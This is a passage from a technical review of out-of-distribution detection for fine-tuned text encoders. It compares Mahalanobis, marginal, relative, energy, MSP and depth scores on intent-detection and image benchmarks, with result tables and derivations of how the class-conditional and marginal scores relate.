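A text in the middle of the cloud has a depth near one half, and an outlying text has a depth near zero. The calculation requires neither a covariance matrix nor Gaussian classes. The average AUROC of the two scores was:

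| Representation | Mahalanobis | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| Logits | 71.7 | 82.4 |
| All layers, concatenated | 90.4 | 96.1 |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2 | 97.0 |

The Mahalanobis score worked best on the last layer alone, while depth improved when it used all layers. Colombo and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian is too strong an assumption for combined layers. Dimension is probably also a factor for the concatenated version, since 12 layers of 768 entries make a vector of 9,216 entries, whose covariance matrix is very hard to estimate. Averaging the layers keeps the dimension at 768, so the drop to 81.2 must have another cause. The low figure for the logits fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding on images that the score relies mostly on information the classifier does not use, because the logits lack much of that information.

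In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, the best layer for a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 varied with the OOD data and was rarely the last one. Nobody can identify the best layer without OOD examples, so the paper computes a score at every layer and trains an anomaly detector on the scores of ID texts. This raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 92 to 94. A plain average of the layer scores lowered it to 74, which agrees with the earlier warning about direct sums. The last layer is thus still a reasonable default for the Mahalanobis score.

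### The comparison that established the method

Podolskiy and colleagues compared detectors on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, with ten runs for each figure. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they tested three simpler text classifiers. One uses only word counts (a "bag of words"). The other two, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, start from GloVe, a set of pre-trained word vectors that do not depend on context. All of these classifiers learned from intent labels. The likelihood ratio also uses LSTMs with GloVe vectors, but as language models. The AUROC values were:

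| Detector | ID labels | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | yes | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | yes | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | yes | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| CNN, MSP | yes | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| LSTM, MSP | yes | 90.9 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Bag of words, MSP | yes | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | no | 91.4 | 97.7 | 83.5 |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score came first on all three data sets. Podolskiy and colleagues say it beat the other methods by a wide margin, but MSP on the same encoder was only 0.5 to 2.3 points behind. The difference on CLINC150 is still substantial in practice. With a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID queries, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepts 7.3 per cent of the 1,000 OOD queries in the test set, and MSP accepts 12.5 per cent.

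The lead is less certain on SNIPS. It averaged 2.3 AUROC points, with a standard deviation in AUROC of 1.9 points for the Mahalanobis score and 2.8 for MSP. Much of this variation comes from randomly choosing which intents to hold out. If both scores rise and fall together from one split to the next, the difference between them may vary less than these figures suggest, but the paper does not report the difference for each split.

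The CNN results show that the Mahalanobis score depends heavily on the encoder. With the CNN, the score beat MSP on CLINC150 and ROSTD but trailed it by 6.6 points on SNIPS, where even the bag of words did better. The Mahalanobis score's standard deviation on SNIPS was 9.4 points, against 2.3 for MSP. Podolskiy and colleagues conclude that training a network to classify intents does not always give it informative representations. They attribute RoBERTa's success to the compact clusters that fine-tuning produces.

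The choice of transformer mattered less. On CLINC150, BERT-base was only 1.1 points behind the RoBERTa detector in the table. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's lead to its larger and more varied pre-training data. Larger encoders also did better than smaller ones, though less so on ROSTD. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, hurt MSP but barely affected detection with the Mahalanobis score. This makes the Mahalanobis score more useful for systems that have to run on small devices.

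### How much of the lead comes from labels

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score beats the label-free likelihood ratio by 7.0 points on CLINC150, 2.1 on ROSTD and 14.1 on SNIPS. These gaps may not be due to labels alone, because the detectors also differ in pre-training. RoBERTa was pre-trained on over 160 gigabytes of text, according to *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. The LSTM language models learned only from the ID queries, apart from their GloVe vectors.

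RoBERTa with MSP has both labels and pre-training, and it beats the likelihood ratio by 5.7, 1.6 and 11.8 points, so most of the gap does not come from the Mahalanobis distance. In the older networks, which have no pre-trained transformer, labels did not produce a large lead. The LSTM classifier uses the same type of network and word vectors as the likelihood ratio, plus labels, yet with MSP it did worse on all three data sets. The CNN with the Mahalanobis score beat the likelihood ratio by only 3.8, 0.4 and 3.6 points. Labels may be worth more when combined with pre-training, but this experiment cannot test that because it includes no pre-trained detector without labels.

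Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, supplied such a detector. They take a large pre-trained language model, fine-tune it to predict the words of the ID texts, and compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to a new text:

$$d(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{pre-trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

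Fine-tuning makes ID texts more probable, so they get low scores. No task labels are involved. The pre-trained model takes the place of the noise-trained model in Gangal and colleagues' ratio. Zhang and colleagues also re-ran the older likelihood ratio and the Mahalanobis detector on the same data splits:

| Detector | ID labels | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | yes | 98.2 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
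| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | no | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Likelihood ratio, older version | no | 88.3 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

The Mahalanobis figures replicate to within 0.2 points, even though the original paper does not specify which token and layer to use. Against a strongly pre-trained competitor, Mahalanobis distance loses almost all of its lead on ROSTD and falls behind on SNIPS. Labels are therefore not necessary for a very good result on these two data sets.

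The SNIPS figures need some caution because Zhang and colleagues used a single split, with weather requests and restaurant bookings as OOD, whereas Podolskiy and colleagues averaged over random splits. Essentially the same method, the older likelihood ratio, scored 95.5 on the single split and 83.5 on the random ones. The single split is therefore probably easier than most, and the ranking could change on a harder one.

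On CLINC150, however, the label-free detector still trails by 6.5 points, even though it uses Llama 2, which is many times larger than RoBERTa and learned from far more text. The version with 13 billion parameters does no better, at 91.5. A lack of pre-training therefore cannot explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are more informative on CLINC150 because it has 150 classes, compared with 5 ID classes in their SNIPS split and about a dozen in ROSTD.

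This explanation is plausible but untested. More classes do not by themselves make detection easier. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* trained classifiers on subsets of CLINC150's intents, and detection got worse as the number of intents grew. Going from 3 intents to 20 brought the nearest class mean 20 per cent closer to an OOD query. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the additional labels must more than compensate for this crowding. When Podolskiy and colleagues merged ROSTD's 12 classes into 3, the AUROC stayed at 99.8, but a score so close to 100 leaves little room to see an effect. The two detectors also differ in that one compares distances and the other compares word probabilities, so the 6.5 points are not a clean estimate of the value of labels either.

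### Where the detector fails

The RoBERTa detector's worst errors on CLINC150 came from mistakes in the data set, such as the weather request marked as OOD. Another was a question about Jennifer Aniston's age, which was confused with the intent for asking how old the assistant is. If a detector accepts a supported request that was mislabeled as OOD, the evaluation counts a correct decision as an error.

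Other errors involve OOD requests that are close in meaning to a supported intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message but none for reading one, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Fine-tuning never requires the encoder to distinguish the two actions. Labels can make the problem worse if the encoder learns from them to associate any mention of text messages with the sending intent.

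The same thing happens on some splits of SNIPS. The AUROC drops significantly when searching for film screenings is an ID intent and searching for creative works, such as a book or a song, is OOD. Podolskiy and colleagues explain that the remaining intents do not provide enough supervision to learn exactly what distinguishes a screening search. ROSTD is easier because its OOD sentences are mostly subjective, vague or emotional, and few resemble the supported requests. Some errors on ROSTD involve ID queries worded differently from the training data.

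Balachandran gives an extreme example of a close OOD class. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups without the Mac hardware group, every detector fitted only on ID data had an AUROC between 51 and 60. A linear classifier trained on signals from one of those detectors, with posts labeled as ID or OOD, reached 88.2. The model did respond differently to the two kinds of post, but the ID data did not indicate which differences mattered, even with task labels for the other newsgroups.

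Poor results on close classes can also come from a mistake in the experiment. Balachandran tested the Mahalanobis score on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, and found an AUROC of only 55.5. Memos had been included in the data used to train the model and to fit the detector. Retraining without them raised the AUROC to 93.7. Anyone who holds out classes as OOD data therefore has to exclude them from both encoder training and detector fitting.

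### How the method ranks now

For fine-tuned text classifiers, the Mahalanobis score is a strong default but no longer the best detector overall. It usually beats MSP and performs about as well as nearest-neighbour scores, but some detectors that use several layers do better. On CLINC150, none of the detectors compared here has a higher AUROC than the 98.4 that Podolskiy and colleagues reported for the Mahalanobis score, though it compares less favourably on broader benchmarks.

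Colombo and colleagues averaged results over 1,440 configurations of encoder, data, random seed and length of fine-tuning. Besides MSP, they included the energy score, which uses all the logits instead of only the highest probability:

$$d(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

A text gets a high OOD score if none of its logits is large. The AUROC for each encoder was:

| Encoder | Mahalanobis, last layer | MSP | Energy | Depth, all layers averaged |
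|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| DistilBERT | 94.1 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 97.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

On RoBERTa, the encoder with which Podolskiy and colleagues got their best results, the Mahalanobis score matches the two output-based scores on AUROC but has a clear advantage at a strict threshold. At 95 per cent detection, its false positive rate was 21.6 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for MSP. The average does not show the effect of fine-tuning length, which ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 steps. Longer fine-tuning reduced AUROC for every combination of encoder and score except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa, which overtook depth after 10,000 steps.

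The results also depend on the task. Depth scored much higher than the Mahalanobis score when the ID data was SST-2 (93.8 against 86.3) or IMDB (98.6 against 93.3), which each have only two sentiment classes. On 20 Newsgroups the two were close, at 98.4 and 97.6, and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, the Mahalanobis score was higher, at 99.0 against 97.6. The Mahalanobis score's weakness in this benchmark is therefore mainly in sentiment classification. For tasks with more classes, which are closer to intent detection, the two perform about equally.

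*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* is a broader study, with over 180 pairs of ID and OOD data sets in four languages and up to 150 classes. The Mahalanobis score on the last layer averaged 92, and MSP averaged 83. A nearest-neighbour score, the similarity to the closest training text, also averaged 92. The best detector computed this similarity at every layer, used data depth to combine the results, and reached 99.

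These two benchmarks may understate the original method's performance, because their formulas use a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one. But their OOD texts come from other corpora, which tends to make detection easier. A score of 99 under these conditions does not show that the detector would flag a request to read a text message.

Baran and colleagues compared eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, but the Mahalanobis score was not among them. Their results still support using hidden representations, since the two best detectors were nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which combines the representation with the logits. When the OOD data were unseen topics from the same collection of news headlines, these two reached 80.1 and 79.9, compared with 77.6 for energy and 74.2 for MSP. When whole groups of topics in 20 Newsgroups were OOD, ViM scored between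 97.3 and 98.6 and MSP between 89.8 and 95.7. Unseen headline topics are thus much harder to detect than many benchmarks suggest, even for the best methods.

Recent comparisons are narrower but broadly agree with this ranking. Balachandran tested a newer detector that switches off parts of the encoder and measures how the representation changes. Across 19 settings, the detector did not meaningfully improve on the plain Mahalanobis score. In the document experiments, the Mahalanobis score beat nearest-neighbour distance by about one point for each of three held-out classes and lost by 0.3 points for the fourth.

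With little training data, the Mahalanobis score's advantage over simpler scores becomes small. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* also tested the energy score with ten training texts per intent. The Mahalanobis score with shrinkage was ahead by about 1 point on SNIPS and on the 3-class version of ROSTD, by 0.4 points on the 12-class version, and by less than 0.1 on CLINC150. The energy score needs no covariance matrix, so it is a serious alternative when training data is scarce.

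The Mahalanobis score can be of little use outside topic and intent classification. *Trust The Typical* (2026) used Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and energy scores to detect toxic text. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of roughly 80 to 84, but all three methods typically had false positive rates above 80 per cent.

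## Labels in the fitted statistics: one mean per class or one mean for all

The most accurate Mahalanobis detectors for text use intent labels both to fine-tune the encoder and to compute the class means and the covariance. To find out what labels contribute to the statistics alone, an experimenter can keep the fine-tuned encoder and refit the detector as if all ID texts belonged to one group. The result is the marginal Mahalanobis score, which Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed for image classifiers:

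$$\hat\mu_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\hat\mu_0)(h_i-\hat\mu_0)^\top, \qquad d_0(x) = (h-\hat\mu_0)^\top \hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_0)$$

The labels $y_i$ do not appear in these formulas. A detector for CLINC150 needs one mean instead of 150 and computes one distance per query. If $d_0$ works as well as the class-conditional score on the same encoder, any benefit from labels must come from using them to train the encoder.

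### An image classifier that does not need class means

Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the marginal and class-conditional scores on their ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as OOD images. Both scores had an AUROC of 93.92. They also stayed close with Lee and colleagues' refinements. Summing over layers gave 98.33 for the marginal score and 98.37 for the class-conditional score, and adding input perturbation raised these to 99.10 and 99.14.

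To find out which directions produce this result, they also computed partial scores, which keep only some of the terms in the sum over eigenvectors. The table numbers the directions in order of decreasing variance, using the covariance that belongs to each score:

| Directions | Class-conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 93.94 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 | – |

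The classifier that was only 20.5 per cent accurate with directions 10 to 512 used the directions of the total spread, so the comparable detection result is the marginal one, 93.94.

The two scores also stayed close on other data. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested two networks with three ID sets and three OOD sets each, and tuned the layer weights on the OOD set used in the test. In all 18 combinations, the scores were within 0.8 points of each other. The results were mixed when they tuned on one OOD set and tested on another:

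| Network and ID data | Tuned on | Tested on | Class-conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN | 43.4 | 76.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 58.4 | 85.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | SVHN | 97.9 | 78.8 |

The marginal score is 33 points ahead in one row and 19 points behind in another. Since the two scores are nearly equal when the tuning data match the test data, the layer weights probably cause most of these differences. Detectors that use only the last layer have no such weights, so these gaps are weak evidence about whether those detectors need class means.

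### The same comparison on text

Podolskiy and colleagues compared the class-conditional, marginal and partial scores on fine-tuned RoBERTa. The three scores performed similarly, and all outperformed Euclidean distance by a wide margin. The comparison is presented only as plots, so the exact loss in performance from dropping the class means is unclear, but it is small. When they reduced the CLINC150 training data, the marginal and partial scores were more stable than the full class-conditional score.

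The marginal score's stability is plausible because it requires estimating only one mean instead of 150. With ten texts per intent, each class mean averages only ten vectors, and its estimation error makes the squared distance from a new ID text to its own class mean about 10 per cent larger on average. The overall mean averages all 1,500 texts, so its error is negligible. Subtracting 150 class means from the 1,500 texts also leaves only 1,350 independent deviations for estimating the covariance, compared with 1,499 after subtracting a single mean. With five texts per intent, the numbers are 600 and 749.

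Podolskiy and colleagues also found that the class means of RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150 are almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Their lengths vary by less than 2 per cent, and the cosine between a text and its class mean averages 0.96. The ID texts therefore lie close to a subspace of at most 150 dimensions and vary little in the remaining 618 or so. The class means of the CNN, a weaker detector, point in more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.35.

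If ID texts hardly vary outside this subspace, an OOD text that leaves it should get a high score. To check this, Podolskiy and colleagues plotted how much each direction contributes to the scores of the CLINC150 test queries. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the OOD queries stood out in the directions beyond the 150th. They did not stand out there with the CNN or with RoBERTa without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned RoBERTa, like the image classifier, therefore has a strong OOD signal outside the few directions that separate the classes.

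### Why the two scores mostly agree

Some algebra shows where class means can make a difference. The deviation of a training text from the overall mean is the sum of its deviation from its class mean and the deviation of that class mean from the overall mean:

$$h_i - \hat\mu_0 = (h_i - \hat\mu_{y_i}) + (\hat\mu_{y_i} - \hat\mu_0)$$

When these deviations are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish, because the deviations from a class mean sum to zero within each class. The total covariance is therefore the within-class covariance $\hat\Sigma$ plus a between-class covariance $\hat\Sigma_b$:

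$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \hat\Sigma + \hat\Sigma_b, \qquad \hat\Sigma_b = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N} (\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_0)(\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_0)^\top$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma_b$ has rank at most $K-1$ because it is built from the $K$ vectors $\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_0$, which sum to zero when weighted by class size.

The next step is whitening, which rescales the space so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction. It turns a representation into $g = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu_0)$ and a class mean into $m_k = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_0)$. The axes can then be rotated so that the first $r \le K-1$ of them span all the $m_k$ and the class means are uncorrelated across these axes. If $b_i$ is the between-class variance along axis $i$, the two scores are

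$$d(x) = \min_k \sum_{i \le r} (g_i - m_{k,i})^2 + \sum_{i > r} g_i^2$$

$$d_0(x) = \sum_{i \le r} \frac{g_i^2}{1+b_i} + \sum_{i > r} g_i^2$$

On the axes after $r$, every class mean equals the overall mean, so both scores contain the same sum over those axes. This holds whether or not the classes are Gaussian, as long as $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible.

For CLINC150 with a base-size encoder, the scores can differ in at most 149 dimensions and are identical in the other 619. They can differ in only one dimension for a two-class sentiment task and in nine for CIFAR-10. Kamoi and Kobayashi also set apart nine directions for CIFAR-10, although they call their choice arbitrary. Because those nine directions sufficed for classification, they probably lie close to the subspace of the class means. If so, labels have little effect in the other 503 directions, where most of the SVHN signal lies, and the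 tie between the two scores is unsurprising.

The softmax classifier derived from Gaussian classes has weights that satisfy $w_k - w_j = \hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_j)$, so its class probabilities also depend on $h$ only through the first $r$ coordinates. Using labels to fit the statistics can therefore change the score only in directions that this classifier already uses.

### The cost of a single mean

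The two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Its classes have means $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$ and variances of 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. The overall mean is $(0,0)$, and the between-class variance is 9 horizontally and 0 vertically, so the total variances are 10 and 0.01. The marginal scores of A, at $(3, 0.5)$, and B, at $(0,0)$, are

$$d_0(A) = \frac{3^2}{10} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 25.9, \qquad d_0(B) = 0$$

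A stands out as much as before, because its deviation is vertical and both scores weight that direction equally. B now has the lowest possible score because it lies at the centre of the single Gaussian, where the density is highest, even though that centre is in an empty region between two classes. Any threshold that rejects B also rejects all the ID data.

The danger is smaller on CLINC150 but still present. Each of the 768 dimensions adds 1 on average to an ID text's marginal score, so the average ID text scores 768. An OOD text that lies at the overall mean in all 149 class dimensions gets 0 from them. It scores higher than the average ID text only if the other 619 dimensions contribute more than 768, which is 149 more than they contribute for the average ID text. The results of Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that this usually happens with a fine-tuned encoder.

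### The relative score keeps only what labels define

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract the marginal score from the class-conditional one:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(x) = d(x) - d_0(x) = \min_k \sum_{i \le r} (g_i - m_{k,i})^2 - \sum_{i \le r} \frac{g_i^2}{1+b_i}$$

The idea is the same as in Gangal and colleagues' ratio of two language models. The Gaussian fitted to all the data acts as a background model, and the score measures how much better a class fits the input than the background model does. In the algebra above, the shared sum over $i > r$ cancels, so the relative score depends only on the subspace that the labels define. This cancellation is not exact if the detector shrinks each covariance matrix separately.

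The following table compares the three scores in the example. The last column gives the approximate threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID points if the classes are Gaussian.

| Score | A | B | Class mean (3, 0) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 25 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Marginal | 25.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Relative | −0.9 | 9 | −0.9 | 2.8 |

The relative score detects B but cannot distinguish A from the class mean, because A differs from the mean only vertically. MSP cannot distinguish them either, but the two scores are not equivalent. At the point $(10, 0)$, far to the right of both classes, the softmax assigns almost all the probability to the right-hand class, while the relative score is $49 - 10 = 39$, high enough to reject the point.

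The marginal score misses B and MSP misses A, so a detector that combines them could catch both. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the marginal score with ODIN, a refinement of MSP that softens the probabilities and perturbs the image. This raised the AUROC on LSUN from 93.0 to 99.4 for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuned on SVHN, but lowered it from 76.7 to 56.4 for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Such a combination also reintroduces labels through the classifier's output.

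### Why near OOD is different

Although the shared directions detected SVHN well, discarding them can make sense for near-OOD inputs, the kind Ren and colleagues were interested in. These inputs may look like ID data in all of the shared directions, which then contribute only noise, potentially a lot of it.

They demonstrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. The groups differ only in the first dimension, where the two ID classes have means of −1 and 1 and the OOD points have means of −3 and 3. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension. The class-conditional score had an AUROC of only 83.1, although the first dimension alone separates the groups almost perfectly. The relative score had an AUROC of 100.

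An OOD point lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's score, with a standard deviation of about 45. With that much noise in both the in-distribution and OOD scores, a shift of 64 gives an AUROC of about 83, as in the simulation. The marginal score would do worse because it divides by the total variance in the first dimension, which reduces the shift to about 7.5 and the AUROC to about 55.

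Experiments on images show the same ordering. Ren and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on one CIFAR set and used the other as near OOD data:

| ID data | OOD data | Marginal | Class-conditional | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 52.9 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |

Dropping the class means lowers detection performance by 4.7 points with ten classes and 22 points with a hundred, but did not lower it when SVHN was the OOD data. So whether labels matter in the statistics depends heavily on the OOD data, even for encoders trained in a similar way.

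The directions useful for detection also change. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the CIFAR-10 images had larger average distances only in the 120 directions with the most within-class variance. A partial score did best with the first 76 directions, at 79.7, and got worse as more were added. This is the opposite of the SVHN result. The subspace of the class means has at most 99 dimensions, which is close to both 76 and 120, but directions with high within-class variance need not lie in it.

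*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* also reports that the plain Mahalanobis score performs poorly on near-OOD images. Adjusting the covariance improves both the plain and the relative score on these images, so subtracting the marginal score does not fully solve the problem.

### The relative score on text

Ren and colleagues also tested BERT on CLINC150, and a BERT-style network on DNA sequences, where ten classes of bacteria were ID and 60 others were OOD. They used each encoder both before and after fine-tuning with labels:

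| Data | Encoder | Class-conditional | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | pre-trained only | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| CLINC150 | fine-tuned | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| DNA | pre-trained only | 48.5 | 60.4 | – |
| DNA | fine-tuned | 55.9 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

On CLINC150, the relative score gains 16.5 points before fine-tuning and loses 0.3 after it, as the plots in Podolskiy et al. would suggest. Before fine-tuning, OOD queries do not stand out in the low-variance directions, so removing the shared part mainly removes noise. After fine-tuning, the shared part contains a strong OOD signal, so removing it no longer helps.

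The relative score depends on at most 149 class dimensions, yet with the fine-tuned encoder it comes within 0.3 points of the full score. The partial scores that Podolskiy and colleagues tested leave out the highest-variance directions, and they also performed about as well as the full score. With a fine-tuned encoder, OOD queries on CLINC150 thus seem to be detectable both inside and outside the subspace of the class means, which would explain why dropping the labels from the fit reduces performance so little.

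The 16.5-point difference does not measure the value of labels in the statistics when the encoder has none, because both scores in that comparison use class means. Measuring that value would require the marginal score of pre-trained BERT on CLINC150, but Ren and colleagues report the marginal score only for CIFAR. Their result does show that an encoder trained without task labels can reach an AUROC of 92.0 when labels are used only for the class means. The encoder's weakness with the class-conditional score was therefore partly due to how that score weights the directions, and not only to missing information.

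In the DNA results, however, fine-tuning left the class-conditional score at 55.9, 16 points behind the relative score, so training with labels does not always make the shared directions useful. The class-conditional score had reached 77.5 early in fine-tuning, higher than the relative score at the end, but it fell as the classifier improved. For a convolutional network trained from scratch, it fell from 66.2 to 53.1, while the relative score rose along with accuracy and then levelled off. Ren and colleagues consider the relative score's stability an advantage, because without OOD examples nobody would know when to stop training.

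For intent detection with a fine-tuned encoder, these results give no reason to prefer the relative score. It would be risky for two-class sentiment classification, where it depends on a single coordinate. A review in the wrong language could be very unusual in the other 767 dimensions and still get a low score.

### Several modes and no classes

Sometimes only the marginal score is available, because the task has no classes. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) studies translation systems and chatbots, which generate text one token at a time from a vocabulary about a hundred times larger than a typical classifier's label set. Treating each token as a class and fitting a mean for each is therefore impractical. The marginal score uses a single Gaussian, which assumes that the data form one cluster, and Darrin and colleagues conclude that this assumption is false for text generators.

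The detector still worked to some extent. For inputs in an unfamiliar language, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 92, against 95 for the best of the paper's own detectors, which use the system's output probabilities. For unfamiliar kinds of dialogue, it scored 84, well ahead of the existing alternatives and just below the best new detector's 86. It did worst on texts about unfamiliar subjects, such as medicine or law, where it scored 78, slightly below simple scores such as MSP and further below the best new detector's 86.

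These results fit the two-dimensional example. Several clusters hurt the marginal score only if OOD inputs fall between them, as B does, and deviate too little in other directions. A text in another language probably deviates in many directions, while a medical text in a familiar language may not. The experiment does not test this explanation. The 150 intents of CLINC150 also form separate clusters, but a single mean causes little trouble there.

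### Normalisation and distances to the other classes

Research on these scores in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used image classifiers, especially those trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which limits what it implies for text. The means of 1,000 classes can span up to 999 dimensions, and many image encoders have only 768 or 1,024. These encoders may therefore have almost no shared directions, whereas such directions make up four fifths of the space for CLINC150.

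Müller and Hein tested their normalisation, which scales every representation to length one, with the relative score as well. Across the same 44 networks, the average FPR95 changed as follows:

| Score (images) | Unscaled | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| Relative | 41.8 | 38.9 |

The relative score is slightly better on unscaled representations and clearly worse on scaled ones. Scaling may already remove the variation in length that distorts the distances. Subtracting the marginal score would then have less noise to remove and might discard useful signal. Scaling also spread the errors more evenly across classes. On one network, the detector wrongly rejected ID images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and from 728 after.

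Scaling uses no labels, so it could be applied before fitting a single mean, but Müller and Hein do not test that combination. Scaling may help fine-tuned text encoders less, because the class means in RoBERTa on CLINC150 already have nearly equal lengths, although the vectors of individual texts could still vary more in length.

Janiak and colleagues studied how properties of the ID data correlate with each score's performance across image encoders. The marginal score's performance correlated mainly with the total and between-class covariance, and the relative score's with the within-class covariance. The class-conditional score fell between the two. These are only correlations across encoders, but they match the algebra in one respect, since the marginal score depends on how the classes are arranged as well as on how compact each one is.

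They also found that the relative score helped most on encoders that had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. On twelve fine-tuned encoders, the two scores each averaged an FPR95 of 37.2. BERT showed the same pattern on CLINC150, although many of the image encoders had seen class labels during pre-training.

Janiak and colleagues then generalised the scaling step by dividing each representation by a power of its length:

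$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\beta}}$$

The representation is unchanged at $\beta = 0$ and has length one at $\beta = 1$. The best value varied widely between encoders and OOD sets. Choosing $\beta$ from ID data alone lowered the average FPR95 of the class-conditional score to 35.3, compared with 36.0 for $\beta = 1$. The choice is based on the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread and the rate at which the within-class variances fall off. It requires class labels because it uses the within-class covariance.

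The distances to the other class means offer another way to use labels. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that an ID image is typically close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An OOD image tends to be at a more similar distance from every class. They therefore subtract the variance of the distances from the score:

$$d_{\text{var}}(x) = \min_k d_k(x) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_k\left[d_k(x)\right]$$

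Here $d_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$, computed from representations scaled to length one. The shared sum over $i > r$ adds the same amount to every $d_k$, so it does not affect the variance. The new term, like the relative score, therefore depends only on the subspace that the labels define. But the first term includes the shared directions, so the combined score still uses them.

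The two-dimensional example shows the benefit, leaving out the scaling step. A has squared distances of 25 and 61 to the two class means, with a variance of 324. The class mean $(3,0)$ has squared distances of 0 and 36, and therefore the same variance. B has a squared distance of 9 to both means, so its variance is 0. With $\alpha = 0.01$, A scores 21.8, B scores 9 and the class mean scores −3.2, so both OOD points still score well above the class mean.

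On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the variance term raised the AUROC from 87.75 to 88.64 and lowered FPR95 from 47.4 to 44.7. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9, so it is useful only when added to the distance. The AUROC gain was about 1.2 points on the two networks with more than 1,000 dimensions and 0.3 on the one with 768. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to the number of dimensions, since 1,000 class means cannot all be equally far apart in 768 dimensions. The means of CLINC150's 150 intents could be, so the method is worth trying on text.

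The weight $\alpha$ is a practical obstacle because Kim and Yoon chose it using validation data that included OOD images. On one network, raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8 to 89.3. They also tried a ratio-based version with no weight to tune, which reached a test AUROC of 88.4 on the same network, compared with 88.2 for the tuned version.

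## Labels in the encoder: fine-tuned against merely pre-trained models

For intent detection, replacing the class means with a single mean makes a detector on a fine-tuned encoder only slightly worse. But the encoder has already learned from the labels. Comparing the same score before and after fine-tuning shows what that training contributes. In Ren and colleagues' test on CLINC150, fine-tuning greatly improved the class-conditional score, but it makes that score much worse on some other data.

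### The geometry of a fine-tuned encoder

Podolskiy and colleagues found compact classes and nearly perpendicular class means in fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150, and found the same on their other data sets. The average cosine between class means was 0 for the 150 intents of CLINC150, −0.05 for the 12 classes of ROSTD and −0.16 for a split of SNIPS with about five intents.

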